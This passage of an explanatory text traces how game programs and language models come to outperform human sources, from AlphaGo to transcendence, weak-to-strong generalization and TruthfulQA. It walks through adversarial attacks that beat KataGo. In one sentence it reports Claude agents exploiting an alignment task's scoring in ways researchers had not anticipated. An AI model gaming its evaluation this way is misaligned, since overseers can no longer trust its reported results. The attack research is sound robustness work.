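Q is the average result of the lines that have gone through that move. P is the probability the imitation network gives the move, N(s, a) is how often the search has tried it, N(s) is how often the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick, crude game played to the finish. After thousands of lines, it played the move it had tried most often.

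The second term makes the search start with the moves humans would consider, but eventually leads it to try the others too. Suppose the search has tried 10,000 lines from a position, 8,000 of them through a move with a probability of one half. That move's bonus is about 0.006c. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that the search has never tried has a bonus of 0.01c, so if the two otherwise look equally good, the search tries the unlikely one next. AlphaGo could therefore choose moves that its human examples suggested were unlikely, unlike the machine built by Ashby's mediocre chess player.

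The human games were still useful. The network trained to imitate them worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on the single best one.

### Move 37

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, 4–1. In the second game against Lee, its 37th move put a black stone on the fifth line in the middle of empty space. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that the move felt like a mistake to the announcers and many of the Go players present. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human making the same move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. AlphaGo won the game, and DeepMind's chief executive,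 Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone was in exactly the right place a hundred or so moves later.

The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual move 37 was, not how good it was. Most legal moves in Go are bad, and a network trained on human play will also give them very low probabilities. If 200 of the moves in a position each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, people would play one of them about once in fifty turns. Lee won the fourth game with the help of a move that Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page also puts at 1 in 10,000. So Fan Hui was probably exaggerating when he said, in a quotation on Google Arts & Culture, that no experienced human would ever have played move 37.

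By AlphaGo's estimate, a program that only imitated human play would have made that move once in 10,000 such positions. AlphaGo made it because its search favored the move despite the low probability that a human would play it.

### AlphaGo Zero and the network trained on human moves

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017, describe a single network that takes a position and gives both a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. Its weights θ started out random. The program played itself, using tree search to choose each move, and training adjusted the weights to reduce

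(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

z is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if they lost, and πₐ is the share of the search spent on move a. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises wrong predictions of how the search is divided among moves, and the third keeps the weights small.

If the network gives a move a 10% probability and the search, after looking ahead, spends 60% of its tries on that move, training raises the probability towards 60%. The next search then starts from a better guess and finds stronger moves, which the network also learns. Samuel had used lookahead to correct his program's judgement in much the same way. The final results of the games kept the estimates tied to winning, as they had in TD-Gammon.

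The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. After three hours, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for months. Another version with a larger network trained for 40 days.

| Match | Winner's training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, October 2015 | Human games and self-play | 5–0 |
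| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Human games and self-play | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master against top professionals online, January 2017 | Human games and self-play | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days) against the AlphaGo that beat Lee | Self-play only | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) against AlphaGo Master | Self-play only | 89–11 |

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as the three-day version to predict human moves. In positions from professional games, its top choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught program was the stronger player, and beat the human-trained one after less than 24 hours of training.

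The comparison is limited because the human-trained network learned from amateur games, and a network trained on as many professional games might have done better. Self-play also used a lot of extra computation, because the program ran 1,600 simulations for every move of its millions of games. The cause of the 89–11 result is also unclear, because AlphaGo Master used hand-made features as well as human games, and either could have held it back. The paper is inconsistent about whether the human-trained network was better at predicting the winners of professional games. It was better according to the text, but a table lists a smaller error for the self-taught network, 0.177 against 0.207.

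None of this shows that a Go program can't be more competent than its builders. The designers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board, the fact that rotated or reflected positions are equivalent, and a type of network borrowed from image recognition. A person could supply all of that and still play Go badly. The program rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and eventually preferred variations nobody had known. It learned *ladders* surprisingly late, though these long zigzag captures are among the first things human beginners learn.

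Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength did come from calculation. It scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. AlphaZero, described later in 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi. Hassabis writes that it mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, the best specialised chess program at the time.

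McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between human chess concepts and patterns inside AlphaZero's network, although the network was never trained on human games. A learner can arrive at these concepts from the rules alone, so they are evidently more than habits that chess players pass on to one another.

### What people learned from the programs

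Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he said afterwards that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong" about tactics people had spent thousands of years improving. If he was right, professionals should have played better once they could study the programs.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after alternatives, which involved 58 billion hypothetical game patterns. They found that the players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made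 previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

Choi, Kang and colleagues studied the same change in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023). According to the summary of their results in *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free program using these methods came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

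The same review describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly while their peers did. This is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement than a before-and-after comparison, because better training or stronger competition might have caused some of the change over time.

Having a program mark the moves is still somewhat circular, because a professional who copies openings that a program rates highly will get higher marks from a similar program whether or not he understands them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human play has moved steeply towards the programs' choices since 2017. The marks are probably right on the whole, since these programs beat everyone, but they don't show whether a player has understood an idea or only memorised a move.

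Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach ideas. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero's chess network that human games did not contain, and represented each one as a list of weights v on the units in one layer. If z⁺ is the activity of those units along the line AlphaZero chose, and z⁻ is their activity along a worse line it rejected, they looked for the v with the smallest total size for which

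v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a v picks out something that is more present in the good plan than in the bad one. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.) They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system play similar positions, and if it seemed to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in those of grandmasters.

In one example, most players would continue an attack on the black king by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, a slow plan but the only one that kept the advantage. The researchers tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, on positions like this, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them again on new positions. The grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves than before and could explain what they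 liked about its plans.

The study had only four participants, so it cannot show how much a typical grandmaster would gain, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with the test. Still, it suggests that at least part of AlphaZero's advantage was knowledge that people lacked but could understand. This matters for the strictest standard for outdoing humans, which is to exceed all human knowledge combined, because Go and chess players had centuries to find the programs' ideas.

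### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program, first published in 2019, that learned by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. Even without looking ahead, one of its later networks plays about as well as a top-100 European player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat KataGo. These programs could make only legal moves. During training they played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could see its network's output for any position, but not its weights.

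The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game while a few of the attacker's stones were still scattered through KataGo's territory. The scoring rules for computer Go gave KataGo no points for that territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

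They then trained a second attacker against the corrected KataGo. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This method had nothing to do with scoring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often didn't show that it was losing until one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. Even with ten million simulations, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

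The attacker was so bad at Go that human amateurs beat it, yet it beat KataGo, which beats amateurs. The three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Earlier research suggested that such cycles should become rarer among very strong players, so Wang and colleagues had reason not to expect one.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. The attacking program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two of those programs, so Pelrine's understanding of the idea carried over much better than the attacker's exact way of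 playing.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the old attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for longer against the repaired networks, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the attack.

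*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker beat KataGo's December 2023 network. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training as well, but another attacker beat the resulting network by building a larger, more oblong ring.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
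| Original | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | New | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | New | 65,536 | 56% |

These percentages don't show whether KataGo was becoming more or less secure, because the attackers changed along with the networks. But each repair stopped the attack it was designed for without removing the weakness. The retrained attacker did need more computing for each percentage point of its win rate, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with far more training of this kind, beating KataGo would take a prohibitive amount of computing. As of the 2024 results, nobody had done that much training, and the ring positions that defeated the program were still easy for a human to handle.

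### Average skill and worst-case reliability

People usually mean average skill when they call a game program superhuman. Average skill is the program's average chance of winning against the opponents it normally meets, while worst-case reliability is its lowest chance of winning against any possible opponent. KataGo's average chance of beating humans who play ordinary Go is close to 100%, but its worst-case chance of winning was at most 3% at a setting well above human level.

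Self-play can leave such a gap because it trains a program on the positions that its own games reach. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one self-play game in a million. Correcting the mistake would barely change its results in training, so training does little to correct it. But an opponent who can steer every game into that kind of position will always win. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that nobody can exploit, but no program can explore enough of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² positions for that guarantee to help.

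KataGo's training presumably included too few rings. This differs from label noise or a faulty objective, because the games it learned from had correct results and winning was the right goal. Its designers could not easily have noticed the gap, since a program that beats all the professionals leaves no losses to study. Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years without anyone reporting the weakness.

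The test was arguably unfair to KataGo. No human champion has to face an opponent who has practised against a frozen copy of him for thousands of computer-days, and a person who lost to the same trick twice would start watching for it, whereas KataGo's weights don't change between games. The result therefore doesn't show that humans are unexploitable, and the professionals whom AlphaGo Zero corrected had shared blind spots of their own. But this doesn't make KataGo any safer to rely on, since deployed programs often have fixed weights, and Pelrine could exploit KataGo without a computer once he had seen how.

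Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In other fields, how much the worst case matters depends on who or what chooses the inputs. A weather forecasting system that errs once in a million days is excellent, because nobody chooses the weather to make it fail. But a fraud detector with the same error rate could be useless within a week if criminals found the one kind of fraudulent payment it always approved.

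## Language models that outperform the people who wrote their training text, 2019–2026

AlphaGo Zero could overtake professional Go players because the result of every game gave it information that its designers did not have. A language model initially has no such source of information, because it learns by imitating text that people wrote. The claim that an AI system cannot be more competent than the people who built it therefore seems more plausible for a language model than for a Go program.

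A *language model* takes some text and gives a probability for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts its parameters to lower the total of

−log p(token | text before it)

over the training text, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to whatever the author actually wrote. To produce new text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned in this way from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Later models also get other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, so the fairest test of the competence claim is a model that has only imitated. In its modern form, the claim is that such a model can at best equal its authors.

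### The case for a ceiling

Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University, wrote in his book *Non-Computable You* (2022) that AI is "no more creative than a pencil". In *Machines with Minds?*, an excerpt from the book, he allowed that programs sometimes surprise him but held that their answers always result from their programming. On a 2022 podcast, Mind Matters' *AI*, he credited the added intelligence in AI to "human creativity and ingenuity infused in the software by the programmer." He also said that AI will do many things better than people, as calculators already do, so the limit he places on AI applies to creativity, understanding and sentience rather than to every task.

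Marks judges whether a program is creative by the *Lovelace test*, which Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed. A program passes if its performance goes beyond what its programmer intended or can explain. The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, since Thompson could not fully explain his tone detector, which few people would call creative. Mind Matters' *Did the GPT3 Chatbot Pass the Lovelace Creativity Test?* reports that Marks tried the test on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. GPT-3's training text included tutorials on multiplication and algebra, but it answered that 1,111 × 2 is 22 and that x = 123 solves 3x + 234 = 567 (the correct answer is 111). Marks concluded that GPT-3 had memorised how words are arranged and had learned none of the mathematics in the tutorials.

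Those answers show that GPT-3 did worse than the people who wrote the tutorials it learned from, since those people could do the sums. They are weak evidence that every language model trained on human writing must do worse than the writers.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms it has observed, using probabilities for how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". Their reason was that the training text contains only the form of language. The passage sets no limit on how well a model can perform, although people often repeat "stochastic parrot", the best-known phrase in this debate, as if it did. Bender and colleagues even worried that a model might manipulate form well enough to "cheat its way through tests" of understanding, and a model that passed every examination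 would still be a stochastic parrot in their sense.

The University of South Australia (2025) announced a study in which David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation there, concluded that language models have a "built-in mathematical ceiling" on creativity and will never rival the most creative people. Because he compares models with the most creative people, a model could still outdo its builders and most of the people whose writing it learned from, even if he is right.

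### Predicting an author and writing like one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, disputed the idea behind all these ceilings in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, then the primes. The writer only has to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict them, and with large primes nobody can do that in a reasonable time. Scientists also write up results after seeing them, while a model has to predict the results from the description of the experiment. The detective story that Finzi and colleagues used as a comparison works the same way.

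Predicting which error a careless person will make is harder than making it, because the predictor has to know a good deal about the person and the subject. Yudkowsky compares a language model to an actress who knows a character well enough to guess his errors and act them out, without being as error-prone as he is.

Yudkowsky then went further and called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disputed this. They argued that almost any task is harder than being human if it must be done perfectly, including predicting what one's own eyes will see next, and that predicting text fairly well might take less ability than a person has. One defender of the post narrowed its argument to the claim that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This removes one reason to expect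 a ceiling at human level, but it doesn't show that any actual model will exceed that level.

A later essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, objects to the phrase "next-token predictor". It argues that, at the level where the phrase describes an AI system, people are also predictors, because they predict what they will sense next. If so, the phrase describes what training rewards but gives very little information about what a model can do.

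A language model that is excellent at predicting text may still produce mediocre answers if it simply writes what its sources would have written. Similarly, an actress who plays a bad chess player has to play bad chess, however well she knows the game.

### Why plain imitation cannot beat the best source

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this into a theorem. They imagined a number k of sources, whom they call experts although they need not be any good. For an input x, such as a chess position, source i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each training example comes from a source chosen at random. If R(f) is the average reward for answering according to f, a model f̂ achieves *transcendence* when

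R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

so it has to score higher than the best of its sources, and beating the average one is not enough.

With unlimited data and no restriction on what the model can represent, the model that does best in training reproduces the average of its sources:

f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If a language model gives each answer as often as the people who wrote its training text did, its score is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the highest. For example, if three writers score 50, 60 and 70, a perfect imitator scores 60.

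Under these conditions, a program that imitates its sources provably cannot outperform the best of them, and it usually does worse. But the proof assumes that every source is equally likely to answer every question, and that the program chooses answers in proportion to their probabilities, which is called *sampling*.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

Programmers can easily change the second of these with a setting called the *temperature*, τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. As τ falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches one.

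Suppose a chess position has one right move and three wrong ones, and every source picks the right one 40% of the time. The effect of the temperature depends on how the sources divide their mistakes:

| Temperature | Model is right if each wrong move gets 20% | Model is right if one wrong move gets 50% and the others 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 29% |
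| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the first case, the model learns only from players who are usually wrong, yet it is always right. In the second, half of the players' choices are the same wrong move, so the same setting makes the model worse than any of them.

Zhang and colleagues point out that sampling at a low temperature is in effect a vote among the sources. They proved that it produces transcendence exactly when always giving the most common answer beats the best source. This can happen with a single source who knows the right answers but sometimes gives a random one, or with several sources who each know one subject and guess at the rest. As with Angluin and Laird's customs official, the result depends on whether the right answer is still the most common one for each kind of case. The designer contributes no skill at the task, since turning the temperature down doesn't require knowing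 how to play chess.

### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and received only the moves and result of each game as text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

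At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, but the third did not improve on its sources. None of the models beat its sources at a temperature of 1, as the theorem predicts.

A 500-point lead corresponds to scoring about 95% in a match, so the first model should have beaten everyone it learned from. Its exact rating is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues also give it as about 1450, and the Stockfish ratings they used had a margin of error of 45 points or more. These uncertainties are small compared with the 500-point lead.

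The improvement came mainly from avoiding blunders. When the temperature fell from 1 to 0.001, Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning for the model trained on the weakest players rose only from 37.8% to about 40%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player often plays sensibly for a while and then gives away a piece. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of the blunders.

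It can't supply an idea that all the players lack, which may be why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the games with the higher cut-off. This fits their explanation, but it is based on only three models.

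Low temperatures also improved several existing language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how well the best author of the models' training text would have answered them.

The chess result shows that a model trained by imitation can beat all its sources. The achievement is modest, since a rating of 1500 is far below a master's. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

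### Three routes past the sources

The theorem's other assumption, that every source is equally likely to answer every question, does not hold for the internet, where lawyers write much of the text about law. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption and described three ways a model can outperform its sources. *Skill denoising* is the vote that removes independent errors. *Skill selection* means answering each question as the people who know the subject would. *Skill generalization* means combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

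To test all three, Abreu and colleagues needed facts that no existing model had seen. They took a network of real facts, such as who holds which job in which country, and replaced the names with invented ones. Each simulated expert had its own version of these facts and wrote short paragraphs about them. The researchers trained a model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete true statements.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random selection of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

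Skill selection can work even without lowering the temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor writes 80% of the text about medicine, a model that samples from what they wrote will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. If each wrote half the text on each subject, the model would score 60%, as Zhang's theorem requires.

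Abreu and colleagues proved that a model can beat both of two sources, a and b, in this way only if the average over the test questions of

(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)

is positive. Here r is how well a source does on a question and g is the share of the text on that question that comes from the source. In plain terms, the people who know more about a subject have to write more about it.

In the experiment that tested this route, each simulated expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, mostly in a few of 5,000 subject areas. With enough experts, the model answered almost everything correctly. The model did better the more strictly the experts kept to their own subjects, and they did so fairly strictly in every run. On the internet, many people write confidently about things they don't understand, so this condition may often not hold.

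The last experiment used questions that needed two facts. If one person knows which company Ann works for and another knows which city that company is in, neither can say which city Ann's employer is in. The researchers trained a larger model on 80,000 two-step facts, each of which a single expert knew, then asked it questions that needed facts from two experts. It answered 34% correctly. A simple shortcut, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, scored 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%. Letting it write down the intermediate step raised the score above 60%, because this splits the question into two, each of which some expert could have answered.

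Denoising and selection can make a model outperform every individual source, but a good librarian with access to all the sources' writings could do as much. Generalization is more interesting under the strictest standard, which compares a machine with all human knowledge combined, because it can produce an answer that nobody had. It was also the least successful of the three, even though the simulated experts in that experiment made no mistakes. The experiments tested knowledge of facts, and Abreu and colleagues say their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills.

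### How far imitation carries

A model that imitates a method, and not just a set of answers, may be able to use the method elsewhere. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that training on long worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game, improved strong models on tests in mathematics, programming and science. Weaker models copied the length of the solutions without learning the method. Performance on other subjects could fall at first and then recover with more training, so researchers who stopped training early might wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing general.

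Chess provides evidence of limits on how far language models can go beyond their training data. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), models played worse the further a position was from those their training was likely to have covered. In the least familiar positions, none of the GPT base models in the study did better than random play, even when the researchers excluded illegal moves. Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models showed the same decline.

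More time to reason helped GPT-5 in every kind of position, and its errors fell most, in absolute terms, in unfamiliar ones. But its average loss per move in unfamiliar positions went from about 16 times that in familiar ones to about 25 times, because the loss in familiar positions fell by a larger proportion. People also play worse in unfamiliar positions, so the models' weaker play there doesn't by itself show that they had only memorised. It does suggest that a model's skill in familiar positions is a poor guide to its skill elsewhere.

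### Students that outperform their teachers

A model trained by a less capable teacher can also outperform that teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) because they expected that people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

The researchers first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with mistakes. Next they trained a much larger model on those faulty labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*:

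PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the same student model trained on correct labels 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as the model trained on correct labels.

| Task | Gap recovered by training on the faulty labels | What improved it |
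|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | From almost none to above 40%, best when teacher and student were close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without labels |

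The student models outperformed their teachers in nearly every case. On the language questions, rewarding confidence raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest teacher was paired with the largest student.

The larger model could do this because it had already learned a lot about the tasks from its original training text. The labels only had to show it which task the researchers wanted. If it had fitted them perfectly, it would have copied every mistake and done no better than its teacher, in line with Zhang's theorem. Students did copy some mistakes, and in many cases they agreed with their teacher more often than the teacher was right. When the student was much larger than its teacher, it sometimes got worse as training went on. But larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones.

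Burns and colleagues point out that the student model's original training text already contained human-level work. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can outperform its most recent teacher, but not that it can outperform the people who wrote that text. They also warn that human supervisors may be harder to outperform. A future model will probably have learned a great deal about how humans think and make mistakes, so it may imitate human errors more easily than the student models imitated a small model's errors.

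Later research has mostly confirmed that the teacher still matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds in which the main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective. It also recommends against training the student too long on the teacher's labels. In experiments in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model with seven billion parameters gained more from a teacher of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion.

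Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 attempt to have AI systems find better alignment methods. Two human researchers spent seven days improving the most promising existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across all agents, and recovered 97%. The agents worked far more hours than the humans and could check their results on an evaluation server as they went. Their success may also have been narrow. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production. Anthropic also reports that the agents sometimes exploited the scoring in ways its researchers had not anticipated.

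### Abilities nobody trained for

Burns's student models relied on abilities they had picked up while learning to predict text, without task-specific training. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of *emergent abilities*, which they defined as abilities that small language models lack, that larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. On some arithmetic problems, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply.

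Arithmetic was also Marks's example of something GPT-3 could not do. He suspected that it solved simpler problems because it had seen them, or similar ones, in its training text. In 2020, OpenAI had reported that the largest GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, and a search of the training text had found fewer than 1% of the sums in the test. Memorising individual sums therefore cannot explain most of its success, although Marks's own examples show how unreliable it was. This success counts against the instruction claim, because OpenAI's programmers had written no rule for addition and had trained the model only to predict text. It does not count against the competence claim, because the people who wrote that text could add.

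In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these sudden jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁴, so as p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 6% to 24% to 66%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers will see a sudden jump even though the model improved gradually. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, most of the suddenness disappeared.

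Critics of emergence accepted that the larger models could add, but disputed that the ability had appeared without warning. Defenders reply that an answer is often useful only if it is completely correct, as with a bank account number. Both positions are reasonable, because a gradual improvement in accuracy on each digit can still produce a sudden change in what people can use a model for.

Giving models partial credit has not ended the dispute. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, and then they began to improve. This pattern remained when the researchers used smoother scores. Schaeffer and other colleagues reported in the same year that results on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on how much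 probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as the right one. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can predict a larger model's particular abilities before they build it.

Choosing the most likely answer can itself make a model's score jump. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 44% and a common mistake 46%, and a slightly larger model reverses those figures. At a temperature near zero, the small model will be wrong every time and the larger one will be right every time, so the score on that question will rise from 0% to 100% even though each probability changed by only two percentage points.

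## How bad training data harms a model, 2021–2026

A language model can outperform the people who wrote its training text when those people make different mistakes from one another, because the mistakes cancel out. People who apply "garbage in, garbage out" to chatbots are usually thinking of worse data than this. In Curmudgucation's *AI Does Not Know The Truth*, the schoolteacher Peter Greene recalls a 1978 programming course that drilled the slogan into him. If someone tells a computer that pi is 3.26, he writes, it will use that figure. He thinks AI works the same way, because its grasp of reality comes entirely from what people feed it.

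Greene's examples involve several different faults. The wrong value of pi goes into a finished calculation, like Babbage's wrong figures. A system that fails to recognise Black faces probably had too few of them in its training data. In another example, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, suddenly began telling users about the supposed suffering of white South Africans. Greene suspects Musk ordered this, which would make the fault a bad instruction rather than bad data.

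A language model would also handle a wrong value of pi differently than a 1978 computer would. If one page of its training text gives 3.26 and a million pages give 3.14, it will almost always answer 3.14. How much harm bad data does therefore depends on the rest of the data.

### Falsehoods that many people repeat

A model can learn a false answer because it is more common in the training data than the true one. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a popular misconception. One is about what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck.

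Lin and colleagues distinguished two reasons for false answers. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough, and a better model would get this right. It also answered that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, because it had learned what people write. The researchers called the second kind of error an *imitative falsehood* and expected larger models to make more of them.

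| Who answered | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37% | 14% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 21% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The fall from 37% to 20% is less alarming than it looks, because an answer such as "No comment" counted as true and the smaller models did better partly by saying less. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with model size. Similarly, the prompt that encouraged truthfulness nearly tripled the share of true answers but raised the share that were both true and informative by only three percentage points.

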